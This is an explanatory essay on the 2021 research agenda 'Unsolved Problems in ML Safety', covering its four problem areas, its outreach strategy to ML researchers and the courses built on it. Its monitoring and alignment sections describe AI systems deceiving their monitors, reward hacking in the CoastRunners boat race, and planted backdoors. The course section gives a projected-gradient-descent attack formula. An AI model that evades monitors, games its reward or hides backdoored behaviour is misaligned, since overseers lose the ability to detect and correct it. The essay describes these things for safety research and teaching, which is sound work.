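# "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (2021) as an introduction to AI safety research

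## The paper's four problem areas and the reasoning behind them

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) is a research agenda for people who work in machine learning (ML), which means building systems that learn their behaviour from data instead of following a programmer's rules. Its authors were Dan Hendrycks, then a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley; Jacob Steinhardt, also at Berkeley; Nicholas Carlini of Google; and John Schulman of OpenAI. They posted it in September 2021 and last revised it in June 2022.

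"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" describes twelve open problems in four areas. Robustness means making systems withstand rare events and deliberate attacks. Monitoring means detecting hazards, misuse and unexpected abilities in models. Alignment means giving systems goals that match human values and getting them to pursue those goals safely. Systemic safety means using ML to reduce dangers in the setting where people use AI, such as cyberattacks and poor decisions. The paper was written for academics and says little about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects). Hendrycks later explained, in a series of posts on "Pragmatic AI Safety", that much of that audience would not have been receptive to a full discussion.

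"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" selects problems that its authors expected to get worse as systems became more capable, or that seemed likely to become harder during the 2020s for some other reason. Their case for starting early draws largely on older branches of engineering. They cite a 1984 report for the US Department of Defense, which found that about 75 percent of the decisions most critical to a system's safety are made early in its development. The internet, for example, began as an academic tool without security in mind, and decades of patches have not made up for it. They also did not expect ordinary software practice to carry over to machine learning, because nobody can read a neural network's rules off its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), a test covers only the cases someone thought to include, and no short patch removes an error. Competition adds pressure to cut corners,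 as when Boeing hurried the 737 MAX to keep pace with its rivals and two crashes killed 346 people.

Schulman and Steinhardt had already co-written a similar paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), with Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Paul Christiano and Dan Mané. It listed five problems and grouped them by cause. A designer may pick the wrong objective, which leads to harmful side effects or to reward hacking, where a system collects its reward without doing the intended task. The right objective may take too many resources to evaluate often, which makes supervision hard to scale. Or the system may misbehave while it learns, because it explores unsafely or because the world differs from its training data (distributional shift).

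All five of the 2016 problems concerned accidents. In the 2016 definition, which *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) takes as its starting point, an accident occurs when a designer has a task in mind and the system produces "harmful and unexpected results", which excludes deliberate harm. The 2021 list drops that restriction but keeps much of the rest. Reward hacking becomes proxy gaming, side effects become unintended consequences, and distributional shift becomes the harsher problem of black swans. Safe exploration and scalable supervision no longer have their own headings, but they are partly addressed by suggestions about teaching systems to obey constraints and verifying statements that people cannot quickly check. The list adds misuse, the institutions that run AI systems, and unplanned abilities that appear in very large models.

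Much of that interest in unplanned abilities came from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Hendrycks had started brainstorming the list about five years before its publication. In comments for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI alignment research, Hendrycks wrote that a version from autumn 2020 would have been "far more confused", because it took around a year to reorient after GPT-3.

### Robustness

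An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model make a mistake. By 2021, most research on these examples dealt with one narrow version, in which an attacker adds a change *δ* to an image *x* with the correct label *y*. The attack succeeds if the classifier *f* mislabels the altered image, so that *f*(*x* + *δ*) ≠ *y*, and the change stays within a small limit, ‖*δ*‖ₚ ≤ *ε*. Here *p* determines how to measure the size of the change. With *p* = ∞, for instance, no pixel may change by more than *ε*. The limit is usually so small that a person cannot see the difference.

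Hendrycks and colleagues object that real attackers have no reason to respect the limit. A malware author needs to get a program past a detector, whether or not it closely resembles a harmless one. Someone who wants to get a picture past a copyright filter can rotate it, or distort it in a way the filter's designers never considered. The criticism comes partly from inside the field, since Carlini, a coauthor of the paper, had helped establish the narrow version in earlier work with David Wagner.

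"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" recommends research on attacks that people can see and attacks whose form the defender does not know beforehand. It also recommends defences that use conditions the standard setting leaves out. For example, a self-driving car has several cameras, and a defence could look for inconsistencies between them, which an attacker who fools only one camera may leave. An attacker who can only send queries to a private model may also be easier to stop, particularly if they can send only a few.

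The area's other problem is robustness to black swans and tail risks, which are events too rare or strange for the training data to prepare a system for. Examples range from a stop sign that a traffic officer is holding upside down to the 2010 Flash Crash, when automated trading systems wiped out a trillion dollars of stock value in minutes.

### Monitoring

It is harder to know what a large model can do than what a classifier of handwritten digits can do, since the classifier can do little else. GPT-3 became able to do arithmetic as OpenAI scaled it up, although nobody had explicitly trained it to. Users of an image-and-text model discovered after its release that adding "generated by Unreal Engine" to a request made the pictures much better. Hendrycks and colleagues infer from cases like these that a laboratory may deploy a model without knowing what it can do, and that future models might,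 with careful prompting, give instructions for building bombs.

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" also raises the more speculative worry that a system rewarded for human approval may sometimes earn more reward by deceiving the people who approve than by serving them. A system that plans well could conceal this from its monitors. The paper cites digital organisms that evolved to "play dead" during monitoring and Volkswagen cars that evaded emissions tests. Neither case involves a neural network, and people designed Volkswagen's evasion. The examples support the claim that evading a monitor is sometimes advantageous, but they don't establish how readily training would produce such evasion.

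"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" therefore proposes a testbed for dangerous abilities, which researchers would keep extending and large research groups would run on their models. It would cover abilities such as executing a user's malicious code, producing illegal content, or writing convincing but false text on any topic. To check whether the tests are sensitive enough, researchers could plant a hidden ability in a model and see if the tests detect it. Researchers could also work on making a model forget a dangerous ability, but the paper warns that training may only obscure an ability that seems to be gone.

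The problem that "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" calls hidden model functionality includes backdoors, also known as trojans. A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when a secret trigger is present. For example, a particular piece of jewellery could make a face-recognition system open the door.

Two other problems fall under monitoring:

- Anomaly detection is the flagging of inputs or behaviour unlike anything the system met in training, and it has to work without so many false alarms that operators stop paying attention.
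- Representative outputs are ones that give people an accurate picture of what a model knows, so that it rains on 70 percent of the days for which the model gives a 70 percent chance of rain, and so that the model asserts only what it has grounds to assert.

### Alignment

Alignment has five problems, more than any other area. Proxy gaming is the one most closely connected to the other areas. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for a goal, and a system games it by scoring well on the proxy while failing at the goal. The paper's example is a boat race, which OpenAI first described in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016). OpenAI's researchers trained an agent to play the video game CoastRunners using reinforcement learning, a method in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. Players earn points for hitting targets along the route, but not directly for progress around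 the course. The researchers assumed that the score would still reflect the aim of finishing the race. Instead, the agent ended up circling a lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same targets, while catching fire, colliding with other boats and going the wrong way. It beat human players' scores by 20 percent, according to a retelling by James B. Meigs of the Manhattan Institute, a think tank.

A person can read a game's scoring rule and fix its loopholes, but nobody knows how to write such a rule for a goal like human wellbeing. One remedy is to train a neural network to score outcomes, then reward a second system for reaching outcomes with high scores. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the second system can still exploit flaws in the scoring. In notation the paper does not use, let *U*(*x*) be the true value of an outcome *x*, and let the network's score be *U*(*x*) + *e*(*x*), where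 *e*(*x*) is its error. The error may be tiny for ordinary outcomes, but the second system searches for the outcome with the highest score, which may have a large positive error and a poor true value. A better search is more likely to find such an outcome. Low average error on test data gives little protection, because the search favors outcomes with unusually large positive errors.

An agent trained to maximize a learned reward function can search for loopholes in it, much as an attacker searches for an image that fools a classifier. The reward function therefore needs adversarial robustness, and "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" recommends that researchers regularly test such functions for loopholes. Monitoring could provide a second line of defence by using an anomaly detector to alert people when an agent starts to behave strangely, so that they know when to stop it.

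The other four alignment problems surround this one.

- Value learning is the attempt to have models estimate things that people care about but find hard to measure, such as wellbeing and fairness, so that a recommender system need not fall back on clicks and watch time.
- Translating values into action is a separate difficulty because a system can represent human values accurately and still act badly, much as a person can understand morality and ignore it.
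- Value clarification would use ML to help people reason about ethical questions they have not settled, and the authors suggest starting with a system that does well in the philosophy olympiad.
- Work on unintended consequences aims at cautious agents, which prefer actions that are easy to reverse and leave alone the parts of their surroundings whose value is unclear.

None of this settles who chooses the goals. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" concedes that companies may choose them and do not always pursue the public interest.

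### Systemic safety

ML systems run on ordinary software, so an intruder who breaks into that software may gain control of an ML system that is itself sound. Hendrycks and colleagues also feared that ML would change hacking, which took specialised skill in 2021. If someone adapted a leading model for hacking, far more people could mount attacks, including against power grids, and they could do it faster and on a larger scale. Defenders try to make attacks difficult, but this works much less well once attackers have many options that require almost no effort.

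Very little research at the time applied deep learning to cybersecurity, and "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" asks for work that is clearly defensive. It suggests systems that detect intruders or notice when a program sends data it should not. A system might also forecast the next phase of an attack, and researchers could judge its warnings by how early they come, how many are correct and how many attacks they miss. The most ambitious suggestion is a model that both finds security holes and writes the patches. Attackers could also use such a model to find holes, so this suggestion fits less easily with the request for clearly defensive work.

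The area's other problem is how to improve the decisions of political leaders and military command centres, using ML to make forecasts and to raise considerations people have missed. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" calls this problem speculative, but justifies it by the close calls of the Cold War, when nuclear weapons worked reliably but misunderstandings nearly led to their use.

### Risk as a product

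The division into four areas has a rationale, which the authors put in a footnote to the appendix. They treat risk as a product:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

Hazard refers to how prevalent a source of harm is, exposure to how much contact people have with it, and vulnerability to how badly that contact hurts them. In the paper's example of a wet floor, a fan reduces the hazard by drying the floor sooner, which corresponds to systemic safety. A warning sign reduces exposure for people who heed it, which corresponds to monitoring. A young adult who slips will generally be hurt less than an elderly person because they are less vulnerable, and robustness corresponds to reducing vulnerability.

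Suppose a lobby floor is wet for 10 hours a month, 60 people cross it each hour, and one crossing in 100 ends in an injury. Multiplying these gives 10 × 60 × 0.01 = 6 injuries a month. A fan that halves the wet hours reduces this to 3. Adding a sign that turns away half the walkers reduces it to 1.5, and if the walkers are also sturdy enough to halve the chance of injury, it falls to 0.75. Halving any factor halves the total, so a researcher who has no idea how to make a system less hazardous can still lower the risk from it by reducing another factor.

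Nothing in the wet-floor example corresponds to alignment. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" says only that alignment makes systems inherently less hazardous. Both alignment and systemic safety therefore reduce hazard, alignment within the ML system and systemic safety around it.

The abstract's wording moved toward this scheme over time. It first described alignment as "steering ML systems" and called the fourth area "External Safety". The current online abstract describes alignment as "reducing inherent model hazards" and calls the fourth area "Systemic Safety". The PDF of the final version, from June 2022, also uses "Systemic Safety", but its abstract still describes alignment as "steering ML systems".

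Hendrycks and colleagues use the Swiss cheese model from the study of accidents to argue that all four areas need work at once. Each slice of cheese is a layer of protection and each hole is a way for that layer to fail, so a hazard does harm only when it passes through a hole in every slice. Even if alignment research succeeded and a system had good objectives, a black swan event could make it generalise wrongly and pursue a bad goal, an attacker could compromise the software it runs on, and people would still have to watch for malicious use.

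"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" calls the Swiss cheese picture highly simplified. Both the picture and the product are most reassuring when the layers fail independently, but the paper's account of deception describes a case in which they would not. Learning to deceive its monitors would make a system both more hazardous and harder to detect, so a single failure would weaken two layers at once.

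### How a newcomer might choose

The appendix also has a table that rates each problem from one to three dots on importance, neglectedness and tractability. For importance, one dot means that progress would reduce the risk of catastrophes, two dots mean that it would directly reduce the risk of "potential permanent catastrophes", and three dots mean that it would do so for more plausible permanent catastrophes. For neglectedness, one dot means that the topic is among the ten most researched at leading conferences, and three dots mean that few papers there address it. For tractability, one dot means that even a large effort would probably achieve little currently, and three dots mean that easy gains are available.

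| Area | Problem | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Black swans and tail risks | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Robustness | Adversarial robustness | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Monitoring | Anomaly detection | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Monitoring | Representative outputs | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Monitoring | Hidden model functionality | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Alignment | Value learning | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Alignment | Translating values into action | 2 | 2 | 3 |
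| Alignment | Proxy gaming | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Alignment | Value clarification | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Alignment | Unintended consequences | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Systemic safety | ML for cybersecurity | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Systemic safety | Informed decision making | 2 | 2 | 2 |

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" does not combine the three ratings. Added together, they put anomaly detection and ML for cybersecurity at the top with eight dots out of nine, and adversarial robustness at the bottom with five. A reader might suspect bias in the high total for anomaly detection, on which Hendrycks had been publishing since 2017, but adversarial robustness is Carlini's speciality and comes last. The dots record the judgement of the paper's four authors, who call the table a rough sketch. Other specialists would have filled it in differently. Hendrycks recalled in the Alignment Newsletter that well-informed researchers often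 made opposite suggestions about the draft, and that some of them thought certain alignment problems unimportant.

Another table in the appendix lists the kinds of risk that progress on each problem would reduce. For all twelve problems, it lists future risks and at least one kind of near-term risk, so a researcher with no interest in the distant future could find a reason to work on any of them.

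"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" also warns against reading the ratings mechanically. A crowded field can contain neglected problems, and the paper's example from adversarial robustness is defence against unforeseen attacks. If everyone moved to the neglected problems, those would soon be crowded too. A newcomer may also be more useful on a popular problem with clear next steps than on a neglected one, like value clarification, where researchers still lack the concepts to make progress.

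## The case for winning over machine-learning researchers with concrete problems

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* says that some of its problems are likely to matter more than others, but does not claim to know which. Its appendix ends by saying that success will in any case depend on "having a large and capable research community". The list therefore had to attract researchers as well as direct them. The paper gives reasons that an ML researcher can accept without having an opinion on human extinction. Elsewhere, Hendrycks gave further reasons to readers already worried about extinction.

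### The argument for ML researchers

The 75 percent estimate in the paper's case for starting early comes from *System Safety in Aircraft Acquisition*, by F. R. Frola and C. O. Miller. It counts critical decisions, so it does not mean that early work would prevent three quarters of accidents. It is also unclear what "early" means for machine learning, because a laboratory can change its methods with each new model, while an aircraft manufacturer settles most of a design before production starts. The figure is a reason to expect problems to be harder to fix late, but it gives little idea of how much harder in ML.

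Researchers also need time to check safety methods, because experts can miss mistakes. Alfred Kempe's proof that four colours are enough for any map passed peer review in the nineteenth century and stood for years before anyone found the flaw. If researchers invent a safety method shortly before they need it, they will not have years to look for its flaws.

Hendrycks and colleagues argued that ordinary software practice would not be enough for ML, just as the methods engineers developed for electromechanical hardware did not cover the new problems that software raised. Faults are also harder to locate in ML, because a neural network lacks the separate components to which programmers can often trace a fault in ordinary software.

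Competition makes all this worse, and regulators may not correct it in time. Safety rules almost always follow a catastrophe, and companies can lobby against them or warn that foreign rivals will pull ahead. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" argues that a strong research community would help with both problems. If researchers make safety methods cheaper, companies save less by skipping them, and regulators can demand more once a solution exists. The paper's main example of competitive pressure, the Boeing 737 MAX, fits this argument poorly because aviation already had a mature safety discipline when Boeing took its shortcuts.

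"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" also appeals to its readers' interest in the success of their field. A severe accident could turn people against ML and deprive everyone of its benefits. The paper points out that nobody asks an engineer for a "safe bridge", because everyone assumes that a bridge will be safe, and it encourages ML researchers to adopt the same attitude.

The appendix proposes a strategy for getting there, with four parts:

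- "Force management" means training people who can build safety measures into advanced systems and operate those systems safely.
- Research includes looking for future hazards and making safety methods cheaper to adopt.
- Protocols are shared standards and habits, such as red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does.
- Partnerships would connect universities, companies and governments.

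### The argument for people worried about existential risk

Hendrycks described the recruiting strategy more bluntly in the Alignment Newsletter's *Concrete ML safety problems and their relevance to x-risk*, written for people who already followed alignment research. He wrote that solving the problems on the list would take thousands of researchers, and that more than a third of the ML research community should work on safety. Discussion of safety had to spread beyond effective altruism, he argued, because that movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, was too small. ML systems acquire desirable properties through many small improvements, and a few dedicated people, however pure their intentions, cannot produce enough of them.

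Hendrycks ruled out an agenda devoted to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, because such research was a "nonstarter" for most academics and many researchers in industry, as he wrote in the Alignment Newsletter. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" omits the term "AGI" to avoid alienating readers, and it either hints at existential risk or refers to a "permanent catastrophe". Hendrycks would try "winning them over with interesting problems" rather than arguing them into alignment philosophy, and would also try to make safety work a source of prestige.

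Hendrycks also thought that researchers who had learned to deal with existing risks would be easier to interest in unprecedented ones. He offered no evidence for this, and someone who learns to protect image classifiers from attack may keep working on that problem without becoming interested in unprecedented risks.

He complained that members of the alignment community sneered at people who worked on adversarial examples, and he wanted them to welcome excellent researchers who did not post on internet forums or subscribe to effective altruism. He also thought much safety research did not need reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind the boat-race agent. Most ML researchers worked on text or images using other methods, and could contribute without giving them up.

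### Anomaly detection for both audiences

Hendrycks wrote that he would have enjoyed discussing at length how anomaly detection reduces existential risk. The paper instead makes a more familiar case for anomaly detection. Nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and air traffic control are dangerous, yet the organisations that run them have relatively few catastrophes. If similar organisations come to run powerful ML systems, their operators will need early warning of hazards.

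Detectors could also catch misuse. People who want a model's help with a cyberattack have a reason to try new methods, because defenders already know the familiar ones. When a detector flags an unusual request, the system can switch to a safe fallback and refer the case to a person. In 2021, detectors for large images could not reliably recognise even random noise as unusual.

Hendrycks told the newsletter's readers that the same technique was indispensable against engineered microorganisms, deceptive or rogue AI systems, and "black balls", which are technologies that by default destroy the civilisation that invents them. The paper comes close to discussing black balls when it mentions that people might use ML to research novel weapons. It cites *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* there, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's article about black balls.

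Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside, then a Yale undergraduate, later wrote that a very good detector might scan hospitals for new pathogens or spot a rogue AI early enough for people to act. It could also keep a cautious agent from doing anything unprecedented. They also listed objections. A warning may come too late to stop a rogue system, detecting deception does not make a system honest, and better detection could make totalitarian government more feasible.

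A graduate student could run the same experiment for either audience: train a model on some kinds of images, show it other kinds, and measure how often it detects the difference. But the reason for the experiment affects what the student should do next. A deceptive system might try to look normal, while most accidents involve no attempt to avoid detection. A student worried about deception therefore has more reason to study how detectors perform under attack, which Hendrycks and Woodside considered a more neglected topic. The paper mentions both evasion and deception, but a reader who thinks of anomaly detection mainly as a way to warn operators is less likely to start with that topic.

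### Pragmatic AI Safety

Hendrycks and Woodside turned the strategy into a programme in their 2022 posts on "Pragmatic AI Safety". They meant it to complement existing approaches, some of which they thought too theoretical for deep learning. They asked safety researchers to copy what had worked in ML by breaking a distant goal into small problems, measuring progress on each one, and convincing anonymous reviewers that the results matter. They also asked researchers to avoid capabilities externalities, which are side effects of safety work that make AI more capable in general. They gave incentives and safety culture as much weight as technical methods.

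The posts by Hendrycks and Woodside explain in more detail why they expected concrete problems to attract researchers. Many ML researchers dismissed talk of alignment, and anyone who began with superintelligence risked a backlash. Money would not win over the leading researchers, who had often passed up higher pay. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two pioneers of deep learning, held academic positions alongside their industry jobs at the time, and a third, Yoshua Bengio, worked entirely in academia. Hendrycks and Woodside thought such people wanted interesting, well-defined problems, and that a shortage of these was holding safety research back.

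The fifth post revisits many of the 2021 problems and explains how each relates to existential risk. Some ratings differ. Adversarial robustness gets three dots for importance instead of two, while anomaly detection drops from three dots to two for tractability. The post also adds power-averseness, which means training models not to gain more power than a task requires. It gets three dots for both importance and neglectedness, since only a handful of people were working on it. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* mentions power-seeking only briefly, as an example of a goal a system might develop unintentionally. Leaving existential risk in the background thus affected which problems the paper listed as well as its tone, because the danger of a power-seeking AI is hard to explain without discussing that risk.

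Hendrycks and Mazeika soon stated this motive in an academic paper as well. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), they wrote that the wish to reduce existential risk motivates much research on AI safety, and cited the 2021 list in support. They also designed a worksheet for researchers to explain how their work affects the risk. They wrote cautiously, noting that people often consider the probability low and that some estimates for the next century were in single-digit percentages.

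### What ML researchers liked to read

The strategy assumes that ML researchers respond better to technical material than to philosophical arguments about catastrophe. *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Vael Gates and Collin Burns, 2022) reports a small test of this. Gates and Burns randomly selected authors from the 2021 NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three leading ML conferences, and had them read or watch eight introductions to AI safety. Between 28 and 30 people rated each one on seven-point scales for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative they found it.

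Steinhardt's blog series *More Is Different for AI* came first. Gates's own talk on what AI researchers think about the risks came next, close to an essay by the language researcher Sam Bowman. Schulman's *Frequent Arguments About Alignment* followed, along with a piece by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Paul Christiano's overview of alignment work ranked sixth. An essay by Ajeya Cotra on why alignment could be hard and a talk by Joe Carlsmith on existential risk from power-seeking AI came last. In their comments, participants often objected to philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on existential risk or fear. They wanted empirical evidence and the views of AI researchers.

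*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* was not among the eight, although two of its authors wrote texts that did well. Gates and Burns did recommend producing more collections of problems that ML researchers could start on immediately, and the 2021 paper can fairly be described as one. Burns is thanked in the paper for feedback, so he was not a complete outsider to it.

With so few participants, small differences in the ratings mean little. If individual ratings of a text had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the average of 28 ratings would have a standard error of 1.5/√28 ≈ 0.28 points, and a 95 percent confidence interval would extend a little over half a point on either side. A survey of this size can distinguish a popular text from an unpopular one, but it cannot reliably order texts with similar scores. Gates and Burns put several of these texts in groups.

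Some problems would remain even with more participants. The texts differed in author, style and content at once, so any conclusion about which kind works best rests on only eight examples. Participants also read them in a set order, so an early text may have affected how they judged a later one.

Gates's talk is some evidence against the idea that existential risk puts ML researchers off. It was among the most popular materials, even though it discusses existential risk at length and Gates is not an AI researcher. Participants may have been polite because they probably knew that Gates was running the survey, but Gates doubted that this changed much and noted that they criticised the materials freely.

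Popularity is also different from persuasion, as several commenters on *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* pointed out. One of them noted that Steinhardt's series barely mentions alignment and makes no explicit claim about existential risk. A typical researcher might enjoy it and carry on as before, while someone who watched Gates's talk would at least learn the basic arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe.

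### Whether recruits should know the motive

Commenters in the same discussion debated whether a gentle introduction was ethical. One suggested starting with uncontroversial ideas and letting people think through the implications, since they might later be more receptive to arguments about existential risk or even come up with those arguments themselves. Another found this frightening, because a technique for making arguments convincing works as well for false arguments as for true ones. The first replied that nobody had proposed saying anything untrue, and that they would want an opponent to approach them the same way. They thought drawing attention to a topic left people freer to disagree than pushing them towards a conclusion did.

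They were discussing outreach in general, but the objection applies to the 2021 paper too. Someone who read only the paper would not learn why Hendrycks considered the work so important. If they knew his reasons, readers who find extinction scenarios far-fetched might not want to join a community whose founders hoped it would prevent extinction, and readers who take the scenarios seriously might pick a different problem.

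The omission is defensible. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" defines ML safety research as having an "emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks", and it mentions deception and self-preservation as possible behaviours of future systems. The reasons it gives are also sufficient by themselves, since finding backdoors is useful whether or not AI threatens human survival. Hendrycks explained the omission publicly in the same year, although in a newsletter that few of the researchers he hoped to recruit were likely to read.

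This defence rebuts the charge of lying, but recruits who lack the original motive are still a practical problem. Hendrycks and Woodside acknowledged that such researchers could drift towards work with little bearing on existential risk. They answered that researchers and funders who did care about that risk would have to keep the field on course. The strategy therefore depends on a small group keeping its influence over a community that is supposed to become far larger.

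Openness may also do less harm than Hendrycks feared. Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers and asked them directly about the alignment problem and the risks from advanced AI. According to *Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers*, 51 percent said five to six months later that the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. This is some evidence that a frank conversation can hold researchers' attention. But researchers whose beliefs change may still be far from changing their research topics, and an interview lets them raise objections that would go unanswered if they were reading a paper.

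Later publications are consistent with Hendrycks's view that safety research could grow without much talk of extinction. A review of peer-reviewed safety papers published up to November 2023, summarised in Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, found that the number of papers had risen steadily since 2016 and that only a very small fraction dealt explicitly with extinction risk. The growth began five years before the 2021 list, so the list cannot have started it. The papers also don't show why researchers wrote them, since a paper in the style of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* would count as not dealing explicitly with extinction, whatever its motive.

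A better test would be to give some researchers the paper's case for anomaly detection and others the case based on existential risk, then compare what the two groups were working on a year later. Nobody appears to have published such a test as of late 2026.

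## The course and programmes that taught the list to newcomers

Posting as Dan H on the Effective Altruism Forum, Hendrycks recommended "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" for its concrete research directions but called it "dense for newcomers" and wrote that he was finishing a course to expand on its problems. He released the course, Intro to ML Safety, in 2022 after about eight months of work. It was a project of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit that he directs.

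### Intro to ML Safety

Hundreds of people had already learned about the field from AGI Safety Fundamentals, a course by Richard Ngo that gives a conceptual overview. Hendrycks and his collaborators wanted to teach experimental research on ML systems instead, with lectures and assignments that a university could adopt. They also thought most existing materials were written for readers unusually open to arguments about existential risk.

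The taught version ran online for eight weeks and required a background in deep learning, the branch of ML that uses many-layered neural networks. It took at least five hours a week, including about an hour of recorded lectures by Hendrycks and a discussion with a teaching assistant. CAIS offered it in autumn 2022 and twice in 2023, when students who finished were paid $500. Anyone else could use the materials online for free.

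A syllabus from 2023 or later assigns *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* as the first week's reading. The course has a unit for each of the paper's four areas, but the contents differ:

| Area | Problems in the paper | Lectures in the course |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Black swans and tail risks; adversarial robustness | Adversarial robustness; black swan robustness |
| Monitoring | Anomaly detection; representative outputs; hidden model functionality | Anomaly detection; interpretable uncertainty; transparency; trojans; detecting emergent behaviour |
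| Alignment | Value learning; translating values into action; proxy gaming; value clarification; unintended consequences | Honest models; power aversion (planned); machine ethics |
| Systemic safety | ML for cybersecurity; informed decision making | ML for cyberdefence; ML for improved decision-making; cooperative AI |

The course moved proxy gaming from alignment to monitoring, where students learn to detect it. One method compares the behaviour of a system trained on a proxy with that of a trusted system and treats a large difference as a warning. The course also moved honesty from monitoring to alignment. It distinguishes an honest model, whose statements match its internal representations, from a truthful one, whose statements are true. A single lecture on machine ethics covers value learning, translating values into action and value clarification. There is no separate lecture on unintended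 consequences.

Hendrycks postponed the lecture on power aversion because there was very little experimental research to teach. The later syllabus still omits it, although Hendrycks and Woodside had rated the topic highly.

The largest addition was a unit on safety engineering. It starts with the paper's risk equation, then covers several accident models. One is the bow tie diagram, which has a dangerous event in the middle, barriers that could prevent it on one side, and measures that would limit the damage on the other. Analysts using STAMP, a model developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson, look for causes in the interactions between parts of a system, because an accident can happen without a simple chain of failures.

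The course also discusses existential risk much more openly than the paper does. Its opening lecture mentions possible existential hazards. In the second week, students can read either an essay on why AI might take over, together with Steinhardt's *More Is Different for AI*, or a technical paper on fooling reading-comprehension systems. From the third week, the readings include parts of the "Pragmatic AI Safety" post that relates each problem to existential risk. The last unit contains the full arguments, a lecture on avoiding capabilities externalities, and an assignment that encourages students to judge the arguments for themselves.

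Besides the written work, students on the later syllabus chose two of four coding assignments. One has them use transparency tools to find inconsistencies in language models trained to make ethical judgements. Another has them implement methods from research on adversarial robustness. The lecture for that assignment covers projected gradient descent, an attack that alters an image *x* in small steps:

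*x* ← Π(*x* + *α* · sign(∇*L*))

Here *L* measures the classifier's error on the correct label, and its gradient ∇*L* gives the direction to change each pixel to increase that error. Each step of the attack changes every pixel by *α*, and Π then brings any pixel more than *ε* from its original value back to that limit. If *α* is 2 and *ε* is 8, a pixel with brightness 100 can rise to 102, then 104, and so on up to 108. A common defence, adversarial training, runs the attack during training and teaches the model to label the altered images correctly.

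Hendrycks and colleagues had criticised this narrow version of the problem in 2021. It suits an assignment because it is easy to program and score. The lecture also covers unforeseen attacks, but a student who remembered only the basic exercise would have learned the part of the field that Hendrycks and colleagues wanted researchers to move beyond.

### ML Safety Scholars

CAIS first tried out the course in ML Safety Scholars, an online programme for undergraduates that it ran in the summer of 2022. Woodside managed the programme and published a retrospective. The programme began with two weeks of machine learning and three of deep learning, using lectures from universities such as MIT and Michigan. Then came three weeks of Hendrycks's safety material and an optional final project. CAIS had planned nine weeks, but the programme took ten.

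Students were supposed to work 30 to 40 hours a week. They received $4,500 for completing everything, or $4,000 without the project. Most graduates said they could not have taken part without the money, and five said the money was their main reason for joining.

The programme's curriculum, *Preparing for ML Safety Scholars*, assigned the 2021 paper in the fifth week. Students had to summarise every section and describe a strength or weakness that the paper did not mention. For that week's discussion, they also read Joe Carlsmith's report on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk.

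Woodside reported that more than 450 people applied and CAIS admitted just over 100. Of these, 63 graduated and 41 dropped out. Thirteen dropouts gave personal, family or health reasons, 12 wanted to spend their time on other things, eight had plagiarised, and eight found the material harder or more time-consuming than they expected. Some students had assumed that the stated workload was exaggerated. Women's odds of dropping out were 5.5 times as high as men's (80 percent confidence interval 2.6 to 12).

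In an anonymous survey, 44 of the 63 graduates (70 percent) said the programme had made them think AI safety was more important, and one said less important. All the graduates responded, because CAIS required them to complete the survey before it paid their final stipends. Woodside acknowledged, however, that leaving out the dropouts biased the sample. If none of the 41 dropouts came to think AI safety more important, the share among everyone who started would be 44 of 104, or 42 percent.

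The survey also cannot show what the graduates would have thought if they had spent the summer on something else. They had to judge the programme's effect on their own views, which is less reliable than comparing answers from before and after. Their answers cannot separate the effect of the 2021 list from that of the other readings, several of which argued directly that AI could be catastrophic. Woodside later thought the programme should have included more counterarguments, such as the researcher Katja Grace's.

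The results are even weaker evidence of whether the list could win over outsiders. CAIS had advertised the programme mainly through effective altruism groups and forums, and 90 percent of the graduates had already had some contact with effective altruism or AI safety. Two thirds had read a book on AI safety. Many were new to ML, while Hendrycks hoped to recruit researchers with nearly the opposite background. The deep learning material was so demanding that students spent about two weeks on ML safety instead of the planned three.

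Woodside planned to survey the students in spring 2023 about what they had gone on to do, and called this "the real test" of the programme. It is unclear whether he published the results. The retrospective shows that CAIS could teach a demanding course to motivated students, but not how many of them became safety researchers.

### An engineer's review

*My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course* is a detailed review from about a month after the course's release. An oil and gas engineer wrote it while taking part in Refine, a programme for people starting out in alignment research. The engineer had watched the lectures and looked through the review questions but had never worked in ML, so the review is more useful on safety engineering than on ML methods. Woodside commented on a draft, and the engineer included the replies in the review.

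The engineer liked the course's practical approach and its use of the Swiss cheese model. The engineer knew the accident models from industry and thought the course explained well why models based on simple chains of causes fail in complex systems. But the course did not seem to use STAMP again after introducing it.

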